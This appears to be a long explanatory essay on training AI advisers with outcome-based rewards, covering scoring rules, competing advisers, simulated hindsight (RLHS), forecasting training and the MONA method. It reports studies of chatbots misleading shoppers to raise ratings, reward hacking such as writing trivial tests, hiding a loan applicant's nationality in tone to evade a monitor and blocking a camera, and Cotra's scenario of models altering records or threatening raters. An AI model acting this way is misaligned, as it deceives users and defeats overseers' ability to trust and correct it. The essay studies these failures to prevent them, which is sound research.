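Another remedy is to let the score distinguish success from failure. Othman and Sandholm found a rule that does this for a single adviser, and it amounts to the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success:

score = y − (p − y)²

Higher scores are now better. The expected score is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q, where it equals q². An honest adviser's expected score is 0.36 if the musician teaches and 0.0025 if she auditions, so it has an incentive to get her to take the better option.

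In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper rule for rewarding an adviser whose recommendation the user follows works like giving or selling the adviser shares in the user's project. Under the rule above, an adviser that forecasts a chance p of success buys 2p shares for a total of p², and each share pays 1 if the project succeeds. The per-share price of each further purchase rises, so the adviser stops buying when that price reaches its estimate of the chance of success, and the amount it has bought reveals its forecast.

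The drawback, as Oesterheld and Conitzer prove, is that these rules can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how much benefit to expect from it. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would again give the adviser a reason to favour predictable options. An adviser might therefore truthfully tell a user that a job is worth 60 points to her, but could misreport how much of that comes from pay and how much from time at home without reducing its reward.

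Splitting the work between two advisers can help. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one adviser recommends an option and receives a larger reward the better that option turns out. The other forecasts the option's results and is rewarded according to the Brier score, which measures accuracy. The forecaster has no influence over the choice, so it can only gain by being accurate.

To reward an adviser for benefit, the developer also has to measure that benefit. For the user who gained £6,000 a year and lost five hours a week with her family, the developer has to decide how much those hours were worth before it can reward the adviser. Asking her to judge the result afterwards avoids setting that value in advance, but Hudson warns that this kind of reward can fail when the outcome changes what people value or how honestly they report it.

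An adviser may also have its own stake in the choice. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will hire a banquet hall whose owner is related to the weather forecaster. Boutilier adds a payment that offsets whatever the forecaster gains or loses from the mayor's decision. The same method could offset a commission that a career adviser's owner earned whenever a user changed jobs, if the developer knew the size of the commission. But the payment does not supply the result of the option not chosen, which the musician never sees. The mayor doesn't have this problem because she sees whether it rained wherever she holds the ceremony.

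### Setting advisers against each other

Hudson proposes using at least two advisers and scoring each on how much better it predicts than the others. With two, each adviser's score is its rival's Brier loss minus its own. Steering the musician towards a predictable option lowers both losses, so neither adviser gains an advantage from it.

The user goes by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for each option. Suppose both advisers claim that teaching has no chance. She then auditions, and the advisers tie. This shared lie is unstable because either adviser could do better by forecasting 60% for teaching. She would then teach, and that adviser would expect to lose 0.24 while its rival would expect to lose 0.6, putting it 0.36 ahead.

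Hudson proves that if all the advisers know the true chances, then in every equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the user takes her best option and all the advisers are honest about it. In toy-environment experiments, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the choice. Models that had already learned to manipulate it unlearned this faster with this training than when the researchers only removed the incentive to manipulate.

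The assumption that everyone knows the truth is a strong one. Suppose teaching still succeeds 60% of the time, but auditioning now succeeds 50% of the time. One adviser knows both figures, while its rival wrongly believes that auditioning succeeds only 20% of the time. If both report what they believe, the user teaches and the advisers tie. If the better-informed adviser instead forecasts 61% for auditioning, the user auditions, and that adviser's expected loss is 0.26, compared with 0.34 for its rival. The adviser gains by steering her towards the option its rival misjudges, but her chance of success falls from 60% to 50%.

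Two advisers built from the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, and when they do, they tie, so neither loses anything by being wrong.

### Scoring results that the advice cannot affect

A developer can also put the adviser in the weather forecaster's position by scoring it on events that the user's choice does not change. The adviser could forecast what share of this year's music graduates will be teaching in two years, and what share will have orchestra posts. The developer can observe both results whatever the user chooses, so the ordinary Brier score works.

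*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) shows that recommendations can be scored in a similar way. If outside evidence will show how each option turned out, the developer can score the option the adviser recommended, whether or not the user took it. But graduates in general may differ from this user, so even a perfect forecast for the group could provide little information about her. A very widely used adviser would also change the shares it is forecasting.

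The adviser may also influence the verdict itself, which weakens the incentive to be honest. Della Penna shows that if the adviser's report can shift the probability of a favourable verdict by at most ε from what an uninfluenced judge would give, and the range of possible scores is L, the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most 2Lε.

For the Brier score, L is 1. Forecasting 0% instead of 60% normally adds 0.36 to an adviser's expected penalty. If the adviser could move users' verdicts by 21 percentage points, as much as one open conversation moved opinions about a policy, it could reduce that penalty by up to 0.42, and honesty would no longer be guaranteed. Larger rewards would not restore the guarantee, because they increase the gain from influencing the verdict in the same proportion.

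### Choices with no agreed measure

Of these remedies, only rewarding the adviser for benefit requires someone to express everything the user cares about as a single number. With the others, the developer can score separate factual forecasts, such as whether she will earn at least £5,000 more after a year, or whether she will lose more than four hours a week with her family. She can then apply her own values to the forecasts without telling the developer how much she values an hour at home.

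Hudson's proof assumes that the decision-maker can rank any two sets of predicted outcomes. If L. A. Paul is right, someone deciding whether to have a first child may be unable to rank the outcomes even with perfect forecasts.

For most career decisions, competing advisers and forecasts about other people seem the most suitable remedies, since neither requires a random choice or an agreed measure of a good life. But both reward honesty only about the questions that are asked. An adviser that never forecasts time with the user's family can't lose points for getting it wrong, so the user or the developer, rather than the adviser, should choose the questions.

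## Training on simulated hindsight

The scoring rules in the previous section need a real result, which may take ten years for career advice. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a model simulate a plausible result, which the rater sees before judging the advice. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They presented an early version at a workshop in 2024 and published the full paper in the Findings of ACL 2026.

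### How advice can inflate its own rating

An AI can get a higher rating at the end of a chat by making the user more optimistic. Liang and colleagues think this is how RLHF can make a model misleading, because training then rewards exaggerating good points and leaving out bad ones.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one available has a 20% chance of having it. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1 to her, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

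| What the chatbot tells her | Her belief that it is 8K | What she does | Benefit she expects | True expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a 20% chance | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| It is definitely 8K | 95% | Buys it | 0.9 | −0.6 |

A developer will reward the lie if she trains on the benefit she expects, but penalise it if she trains on the true expected benefit.

The paper defines these two quantities formally. A person's benefit is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow the conversation:

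U = Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

The conversation ends at step k, and N is the number of later steps that count. At step t, sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ is what the person does. θ stands for what she values, and γ is the discount factor. Let EU(s, z) be the benefit to expect if the world is in state s and the person leaves the conversation in state of mind z. Then:

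Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is what the person believes about the world after the conversation, and P is the simulating model's estimate of the world, given its own information w. The person's state of mind z still affects the hindsight value, because a misled shopper buys the wrong set. But it no longer affects the estimate of whether the set is 8K, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the set sound better than it is.

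### What the theorem covers

A simulation has to stop somewhere, so the rater never sees every consequence. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. If each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and the rater sees N steps, the apparent difference in benefit between two advisers is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If a step is a week and the discount factor is 0.99, the error could be as much as 59% of the largest possible difference after one year, and 0.5% after ten years. With a discount factor of 0.999, these limits are 95% and 59%. The limit therefore shrinks quickly only if the developer has chosen a discount factor that gives late results little weight.

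A second result applies this limit to raters' choices. It assumes that a rater prefers the first of two outcomes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is how much better the first outcome is and β is how reliably the rater notices the difference. If β is 1 and D is 2, the rater picks the better outcome 88% of the time. If unseen consequences could change D by up to 0.5 either way, that figure could be anywhere from 82% to 92%.

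Both results are about how far ahead the rater sees, and they don't put a bound on how wrong a simulated future can be. They assume that raters' mistakes are random, but outcome bias pushes raters in a consistent direction. They also treat people's values as fixed, so they don't cover the manipulation of values discussed earlier.

### The procedure

In the experiments, language models played every part in the training:

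1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needs.
4. The customer says which shop gave better service, taking into account both the conversation and the result.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences.

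The RLHF version left out the third step. A model supplied the ratings for this version too, so the comparison tests the timing of feedback and does not involve human raters. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 preferences for training and 1,000 for validation.

The customer gets only limited information about the result under "partial hindsight", much as a real buyer would, and full information under "oracle hindsight". In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. She bought it and got the racks she needed, and since she didn't know about the cheaper model, she had no reason to complain. A simulator can in principle solve this problem of seeing only the chosen option, described in the previous section, by showing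 the other options too.

Simulation could also produce a hundred versions of the ten years after the accountant's decision, whereas waiting would show only one. Averaging the verdicts would remove most of the effect of luck.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

The researchers trained two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024). A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and served as the world model. The chatbots gave advice on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, and each feature was listed as present, listed as absent, or left unspecified. Only the chatbot could see these descriptions, so the customer had to ask it about them.

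The measure of real benefit, which the paper calls true utility, works like this:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

The customer who paid $950 for the dishwasher therefore scored 0.81 (770/950).

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The researchers trained the chatbot with either PPO, which uses a reward model as in standard RLHF, or DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly on the recorded preferences.

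| Training | Customers' rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During PPO with immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose while true utility fell. By the end, customers gave almost the highest possible rating, but at least 71% of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, since no other result scores below zero. Partial hindsight reduced the gap between satisfaction and true utility from 1.68 to 0.23, but true utility was still only 0.18, a little better than buying nothing.

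The gap under immediate feedback was larger with PPO than with DPO, probably because PPO lets the chatbot try new answers and learn which exaggerations score well. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern on the restaurant and course tasks. RLHF raised immediate satisfaction but lowered true utility, while RLHS raised true utility substantially.

### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

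| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost useless for comparing the two chatbots. The difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. If it were real, a developer would need about 6,200 people per chatbot to detect it, and would then choose the worse chatbot. The immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for RLHS but not for RLHF.

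The study is good evidence that learning the result can correct a rating based on false information. The second rating fell sharply for the chatbot that had misled people and barely changed for the other. But the participants learned a fact about the product and did not judge a simulated future. They were also shopping to meet someone else's requirement in a task that took about five minutes, so none of them had to live with a bad purchase.

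### Effects on other tests

Training on shopping conversations also changed how the models did on unrelated tests. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B on two sets of tests, HaluEval and TrustLLM.

| Test | Before training | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising invented answers (HaluEval) | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Recognising invented claims in summaries (HaluEval) | 58% | 51% | 60% |
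| Average accuracy on hallucination tasks (TrustLLM) | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Refusing to reveal private information (TrustLLM) | 62% | 58% | 71% |

On the HaluEval tests, which ask for a yes or no, the model trained with RLHF did about as well as guessing. RLHS improved on the original model only slightly on HaluEval, but by more on the TrustLLM tests. It also did better than RLHF on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer by repeating common mistakes. Rewarding lies about televisions seems to have made the model's answers worse on subjects other than shopping, and rewarding honest answers seems to have improved them.

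### If the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues answer this worry with an argument about incentives. A simulator may be inaccurate, but if its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, the chatbot cannot increase them by lying. They argue that this holds even if the chatbot's own model simulates the results, and they expect the method to improve as models get better at predicting the world, whether or not those models are aligned.

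In one test, Llama-2-7B simulated the results of its own advice. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. An inaccurate simulator was therefore much better than none. But the test was easy, because the correct result of each purchase followed directly from the list of features.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) gives another reason not to require perfectly realistic simulations. A small model that practised office tasks in a simulated environment scored 64.7 on tasks involving two applications, while one that practised in the real environment scored 60.8. The real software returned short, fixed error messages, while the simulator could return messages with specific reasons, such as a meeting clashing with a lunch break.

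The incentive argument shows that a chatbot cannot gain by distorting the simulation, but training can still reward it for exploiting mistakes the simulator already makes. Suppose 60% of people who stay in their jobs do well and only 50% of those who leave do, but the simulator predicts that 70% of leavers will do well. Even if it never exaggerates, a chatbot trained on simulated results will learn to recommend leaving, and its users' chance of doing well will fall from 60% to 50%. The simulated ratings will improve, so the developer will see no sign of the problem.

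Blind spots that the adviser and the simulator share are harder to notice. If neither accounts for the chance that a new firm will have too few customers, no simulated accountant will have that problem, and the adviser won't learn to ask about it.

The adviser's words must also stay out of the simulation, and Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. That is easy for a shop with a product list, but much of the information a career simulator needs about a user will come from that conversation. A developer could give the simulator only what the user said, but the user may have repeated the adviser's claims.

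### From televisions to careers

The shopper knows from the start that she needs a television with 8K resolution, and she can check whether she got one immediately after buying. The accountant has no such fixed requirement, and the results of her choice arrive over ten years. The course-advice task measured whether a course had a required feature at a good price, not whether anyone learned anything or found work, so it is less like her situation than it sounds.

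Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. They also note that people may value the same result differently, and suggest tailoring simulations to each user.

The simulated people also have to behave like real ones. In a separate study, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of 10 shopping scenarios and compared the majority's preferred shop with the simulated customer's. The two matched in every scenario, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But with only 10 scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of matching in all 10.

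Majority preferences also hide disagreement. If 60% of people prefer the first shop in every scenario, a model that always picks the first shop will match every majority but only 60% of individual preferences. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar figure for GPT-4o-mini, which predicted individual buyers' responses with 61.6% accuracy. The task and model were different, but an adviser for individuals needs to predict individual responses accurately.

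*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that ordinary chat models simulate people poorly because they are too predictable, cooperative and well organised. An AI adviser trained on such simulated users may never encounter someone who follows half its advice and forgets the rest. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, describes efforts to simulate users who are vague or emotional, or have a lasting personality.

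### Newer models and real users

Nobody appears to have repeated the RLHS experiments independently on a current model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further evidence that RLHF makes models indifferent to the truth, but it reuses the Llama models that Liang and colleagues trained. Other research tests parts of the explanation.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions about how readily to agree with people. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. But people who used the accurate version rated it as less satisfying and less respectful. Immediate ratings can therefore favour a less accurate assistant. People may simply dislike being contradicted, so the result does not show that inflated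 expectations were the cause. The emails people wrote with each version's help did not differ significantly in quality.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to real consequences, using more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted. But it was above average where users had come to believe something false, and most of them still believed it, so their ratings didn't reflect the error.

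The researchers also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share that encouraged users to hand over their judgment barely changed. So a reward model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness may push less strongly towards misleading people than immediate feedback did in the shopping experiments. But picking among 32 answers applies much weaker pressure than full training.

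Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people to rate the same answers twice. Their browser extension requested one rating after a chat and another when a related email appeared, on average 44 hours later. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs of ratings and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a ChatGPT answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The drop in trust fits the idea that early ratings are too generous, but all the ratings came from eight people and most concerned homework. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly, and five tests at the 5% level have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

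### Other uses of simulated consequences

The work most similar to RLHS is *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), which uses simulated long-term consequences to refine the reward. The method's answers beat the strongest competing method's more than 70% of the time on average across several safety tests. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) applies a similar idea to single steps in household tasks. A world model predicts what the agent would see after each possible action, a second model estimates the chance of success from there, and the agent learns by comparing these estimates. These tasks end within 40 steps, and the software can check whether the agent succeeded.

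Simulated consequences can also serve a very different goal, user engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender system by rewarding it for engagement from simulated users. The simulator can show the same user several items from the same starting point, which is difficult with a real person because seeing one item changes how they respond to the next. But engagement can be high even when a service does its users no good, as an earlier section explained.

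## Training on real outcomes that arrive late

A model trained on a simulator learns the simulator's mistakes. Real results avoid this problem but arrive late. In forecasting, developers have found a way to train on real results without waiting for them.

### Practising on questions that time has answered

The developer picks a question whose answer is already known, such as whether a central bank cut interest rates in January 2025. The model sees only news from before a date earlier than the outcome and gives a probability. The developer then scores that probability against what happened. One training run can cover thousands of these questions.

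*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The predictor, the model in training, sees only articles published before the cutoff date. The resolver, a separate model that never changes, reads later articles and determines what happened. The resolver never sees the forecasts, so the predictor can't raise its reward by persuading it. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual result, which is a strictly proper scoring rule like the Brier score. A 90% forecast receives a reward of −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't.

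They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,120 questions generated from news, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They then tested it on later questions, including 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions, training reduced its Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model did little better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. The typical gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 22 percentage points to 10. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

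A year earlier, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) described a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of the model's forecasts for each question gave a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which is probably a far larger model. Polymarket's own prices were much more accurate than either, with a score of 0.151.

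These models forecast from articles that someone else had chosen. Two projects from October 2026 train agents that look for their own evidence. In *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model searches the news and makes a forecast at several dates before an event, and each forecast is scored against the same final result. Using several dates turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Training lowered the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air, another open-weight model, from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. With one date per event, training lowered the first score only to 0.668. These scores are higher than those above because many of the questions have more than two possible answers and the score adds up the errors on all of them.

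Ye and colleagues also checked whether training had made GLM-4.5-Air better at finding evidence or at using it. They gave several models the articles it had found before and after training. The articles found after training improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

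The other project, *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), trained a small agent on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its calibration error fell by 31%, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. That difference could easily be chance, although Afifi and colleagues present it as beating the frontier. Answering 50% every time would have beaten both. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any that looked nearly settled from market prices. Even so, the market's prices scored 0.189, and no model reliably beat them, even when it was given those prices.

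### How later facts leak in

Practice on past events doesn't teach a model to predict if it can find out what happened. The model may have read about an event in its original training, so developers use events that happened after that training data ends. Search results can also reveal the outcome, because a page may have the wrong date or someone may have updated it since. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove pages dated after the cutoff, and have a language model check each remaining result. This filtering matters more when the model chooses its own searches, because a search that gets past the filter and finds the answer will earn a high score, and training will reinforce it.

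The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a developer has 100 questions, written in January, about whether something will happen by the end of December, and 30 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. If the developer collects the settled questions at the end of June, there will be about 15, all with the answer yes. Turtel and colleagues (2025) therefore tested their model only on questions that were originally due to close before they collected the data. They trained the model on each question once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the answers instead of how to forecast.

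### Drift towards 0% and 100%

The same study found that one standard training method, GRPO, made the model's forecasts far too confident. GRPO divides each attempt's score by the standard deviation of its group. After this training, many forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%. When the researchers left out the division, that share was 7.9%.

To see why the division matters, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model forecasts it twice, at 75% and 85%.

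| Result | Brier loss of 75% | Brier loss of 85% | Advantage of 85% | Advantage after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (80% of the time) | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | +0.04 | +1 against −1 |
| Doesn't happen (20%) | 0.5625 | 0.7225 | −0.16 | −1 against +1 |

Without the division, the small frequent gain and the large rare loss cancel (0.8 × 0.04 = 0.2 × 0.16). They should cancel, because both forecasts are 5 points off. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size, so training favours the bolder forecast, which wins four times out of five. The same then happens with 90% and 95%, and the forecasts keep moving towards certainty.

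Ye and colleagues prove a more general version for questions with several answers. The distortion can also make forecasts too cautious in that setting, although in their experiments it made them too extreme. The model picked the right answer about as often with the division as without it, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

In the 2025 study, leaving out the division caused a different fault, with some answers switching between English and Chinese or breaking down into gibberish. Penalties for such answers made them less common. With the penalties in place, 13.1% of forecasts on the larger training set were extreme.

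### Why forecasting is the easy case

A forecast rarely affects the event it predicts. A famous economist who predicts a bank run may cause one, but a model practising on last year's news can't affect events that have already happened. The developer can therefore score any of the model's forecasts against the recorded result, even if the model did not exist when the event took place.

If a new adviser would have told someone to do the opposite of what they did, the records contain no result to score that advice against.

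Forecasts can also be scored without a value judgment. Whoever resolves the question only has to check whether the bank cut rates, while someone judging the accountant's move has to decide how much her lost savings matter compared with having work she enjoys.

The delays are also much shorter. The 2026 *Future-as-Label* study used questions about outcomes days or weeks away, and Afifi and colleagues used questions about outcomes 7 to 90 days away. Training on ten-year questions in the same way would require a model with no training data from the past ten years, so it would have very little information about the present job market.

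### A provisional reward, corrected later

A developer that trains an adviser on the results of its advice has to wait for those results, but training can continue in the meantime. One proposal for doing this appeared in the comments on Cotra's 2022 post *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which imagines a company training a very capable model, called Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task. A reader doubted that Alex would care much about the distant future, because the company would prefer quick training. The reply was that the company could immediately give Alex a reward based on the company's best guess, then keep editing that reward as more information came in. The final reward for an hour-long task could then depend on events months later.

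For the accountant, the developer might start with a reward of 9 out of 10, based on how she felt at the end of the chat. It would lower the reward to 3 after a bad first year, then raise it to 8 after ten years. The adviser would start learning on the first day, and each correction would undo part of an earlier mistake. A surrogate index could give a better first guess than her mood. The last correction would come too late to train the model that gave the advice, but it could help train a successor.

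Later corrections remove the reward for tricks that work only briefly. If the adviser steers people towards jobs with a signing bonus, it gets credit for their good first-year pay but loses that credit when the fourth-year figures arrive.

The worry is that corrections also reward the adviser for influencing anything that happens before the last correction. If the reward is final when the chat ends, the adviser gains nothing by changing what the user will say in a survey next year. If the reward can still be corrected for a year, the adviser gains from every message that makes her answer more favourable, and from persuading unhappy users not to answer. Training could then produce a model that plans months ahead and acts to control how its results look. The person who proposed these corrections thought companies would make them by default because they make a model better at long-range planning.

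Cotra describes how a capable enough model could earn high rewards by producing good results, but also by altering records, threatening the people who give the rewards or taking control of the rewards. If the company training the model caught an attempt and punished it, the model might learn to be more patient instead of more honest. She assumes the company races ahead with only the obvious precautions, though she says she chose this assumption to make the argument clear, not because she believes it. Her argument doesn't depend on rewards arriving months late, but a long delay gives a model more time to affect what the judges will see.

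### MONA: judge each step by what an overseer expects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting the link between later results and earlier actions. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. The method works like this:

1. The AI takes one step, such as sending a message.
2. An overseer rates the step without seeing its consequences. The rating includes how useful the overseer expects the step to be in the long run.
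3. Training makes that step more or less likely according to this rating alone.
4. The AI takes its next step. Whatever that step earns has no effect on how training treats the first one.

MONA therefore ignores the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would count. The AI can still learn to do things that bring benefits much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. At every step of a task, MONA uses the advance approval that an earlier section described as a guard against changing the judges.

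MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want, and the multi-step kind needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to set up later rewards, although it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three small tasks, using the same ratings for both, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

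In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, thorough tests.

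In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model conveyed nationality through tone instead, which the monitor did not detect. Its rewrite described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the rewrite warned that the same income left very little to spare. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

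The third task was a simple game in which the AI was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in, so an AI that first obstructs the camera's view can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's data for a version with a neural network. Ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA led to no cheating and to the intended behavior 99.9% of the time.

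The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the copy's success as the rating for the rewritten application. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen copy responded to the signal. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the simulated kind that Liang and colleagues use. Showing raters a simulated outcome can stop a chatbot from misleading a shopper in one reply, but it also rewards plans that work for reasons the rater doesn't understand.

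### The performance given up

The best-known example of what MONA would lose is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA could probably not have learned it. Silver and Sutton warned of this loss when they objected to human prejudgement. But the rules of Go define winning perfectly. When the measure of success has flaws, a baffling move with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw, and an overseer often can't tell which.

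MONA also doesn't prevent a single bad step that the overseer likes. If the adviser flatters the accountant in one reply and the overseer is fooled too, training will reinforce the flattery, as RLHF does. MONA's designers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For a career adviser, that might mean rating messages one at a time rather than a year's worth together.

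In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first. They expected MONA to matter once AI systems became good enough to hide reward hacking from monitors. Models have become much more capable since, so that advice may need reconsidering.

Little work has tested the method further. Heath replaced the perfect approval used in the camera game with approval that a model learned from examples, which is closer to what a real developer would have. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it had probably not learned enough to do the task or to cheat. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

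*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) examines when step-by-step rewards lead to the best final result. They do when the rewards, added up over the task, rank the best action first, whatever their exact size. Under MONA the AI doesn't add up later rewards, so the ratings at each step have to rank the actions correctly on their own. The overseer still doesn't need exact values. An overseer who values a part-time trial at 8 and resigning immediately at 6, when the true values are 5 and 2, will still train the adviser to suggest the trial. But ratings based only on the latest information can get the order wrong. An overseer who reads only the adviser's last message may approve of "resign now" because they missed the debts the user mentioned ten messages earlier.

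### Reliable results or a good overseer

Suppose a career adviser could learn any of four strategies. The table rates each out of 10.

| Strategy | Real benefit to users | Result in the one-year survey | Benefit the overseer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, sound advice | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar but excellent advice | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Messages over many months that improve survey answers | 1 | 9 | 1 |
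| Advice that sounds wise but fails | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Training on the survey selects the messages, which have a real benefit of 1. If the survey were accurate, training on it would select the excellent advice, which has a benefit of 8. MONA selects the advice that sounds wise, which has a benefit of 2. If the overseer weren't misled by how that advice sounds, MONA would select the conventional advice, which has a benefit of 5. It would select the excellent advice only if the overseer also recognised its value beforehand.

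Training on results is therefore the better choice when developers can measure them honestly and the AI has no way to influence the measurement, as in forecasting. MONA is better when the AI could tamper with the results and the overseer can accurately judge a plan before it is carried out. With MONA, developers also don't have to wait for the results. Career advice meets neither set of conditions well, because surveys are easy to influence and people are poor at predicting how a career will go.

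A developer could combine the two by training a forecasting model on past events and letting the overseer consult it before rating a step. The overseer would then have better foresight, and the adviser would still not be rewarded for the later results of its own advice. Farquhar and colleagues consider a similar setup, in which the overseer consults a prediction market, and warn that the overseer could end up approving cheating without knowing about it. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The same could happen with a forecasting model trained on data from the adviser's own past users, which would show that the months of messages led to good surveys. It would be safer to have the model predict the user's pay, hours and savings, and not the survey score.
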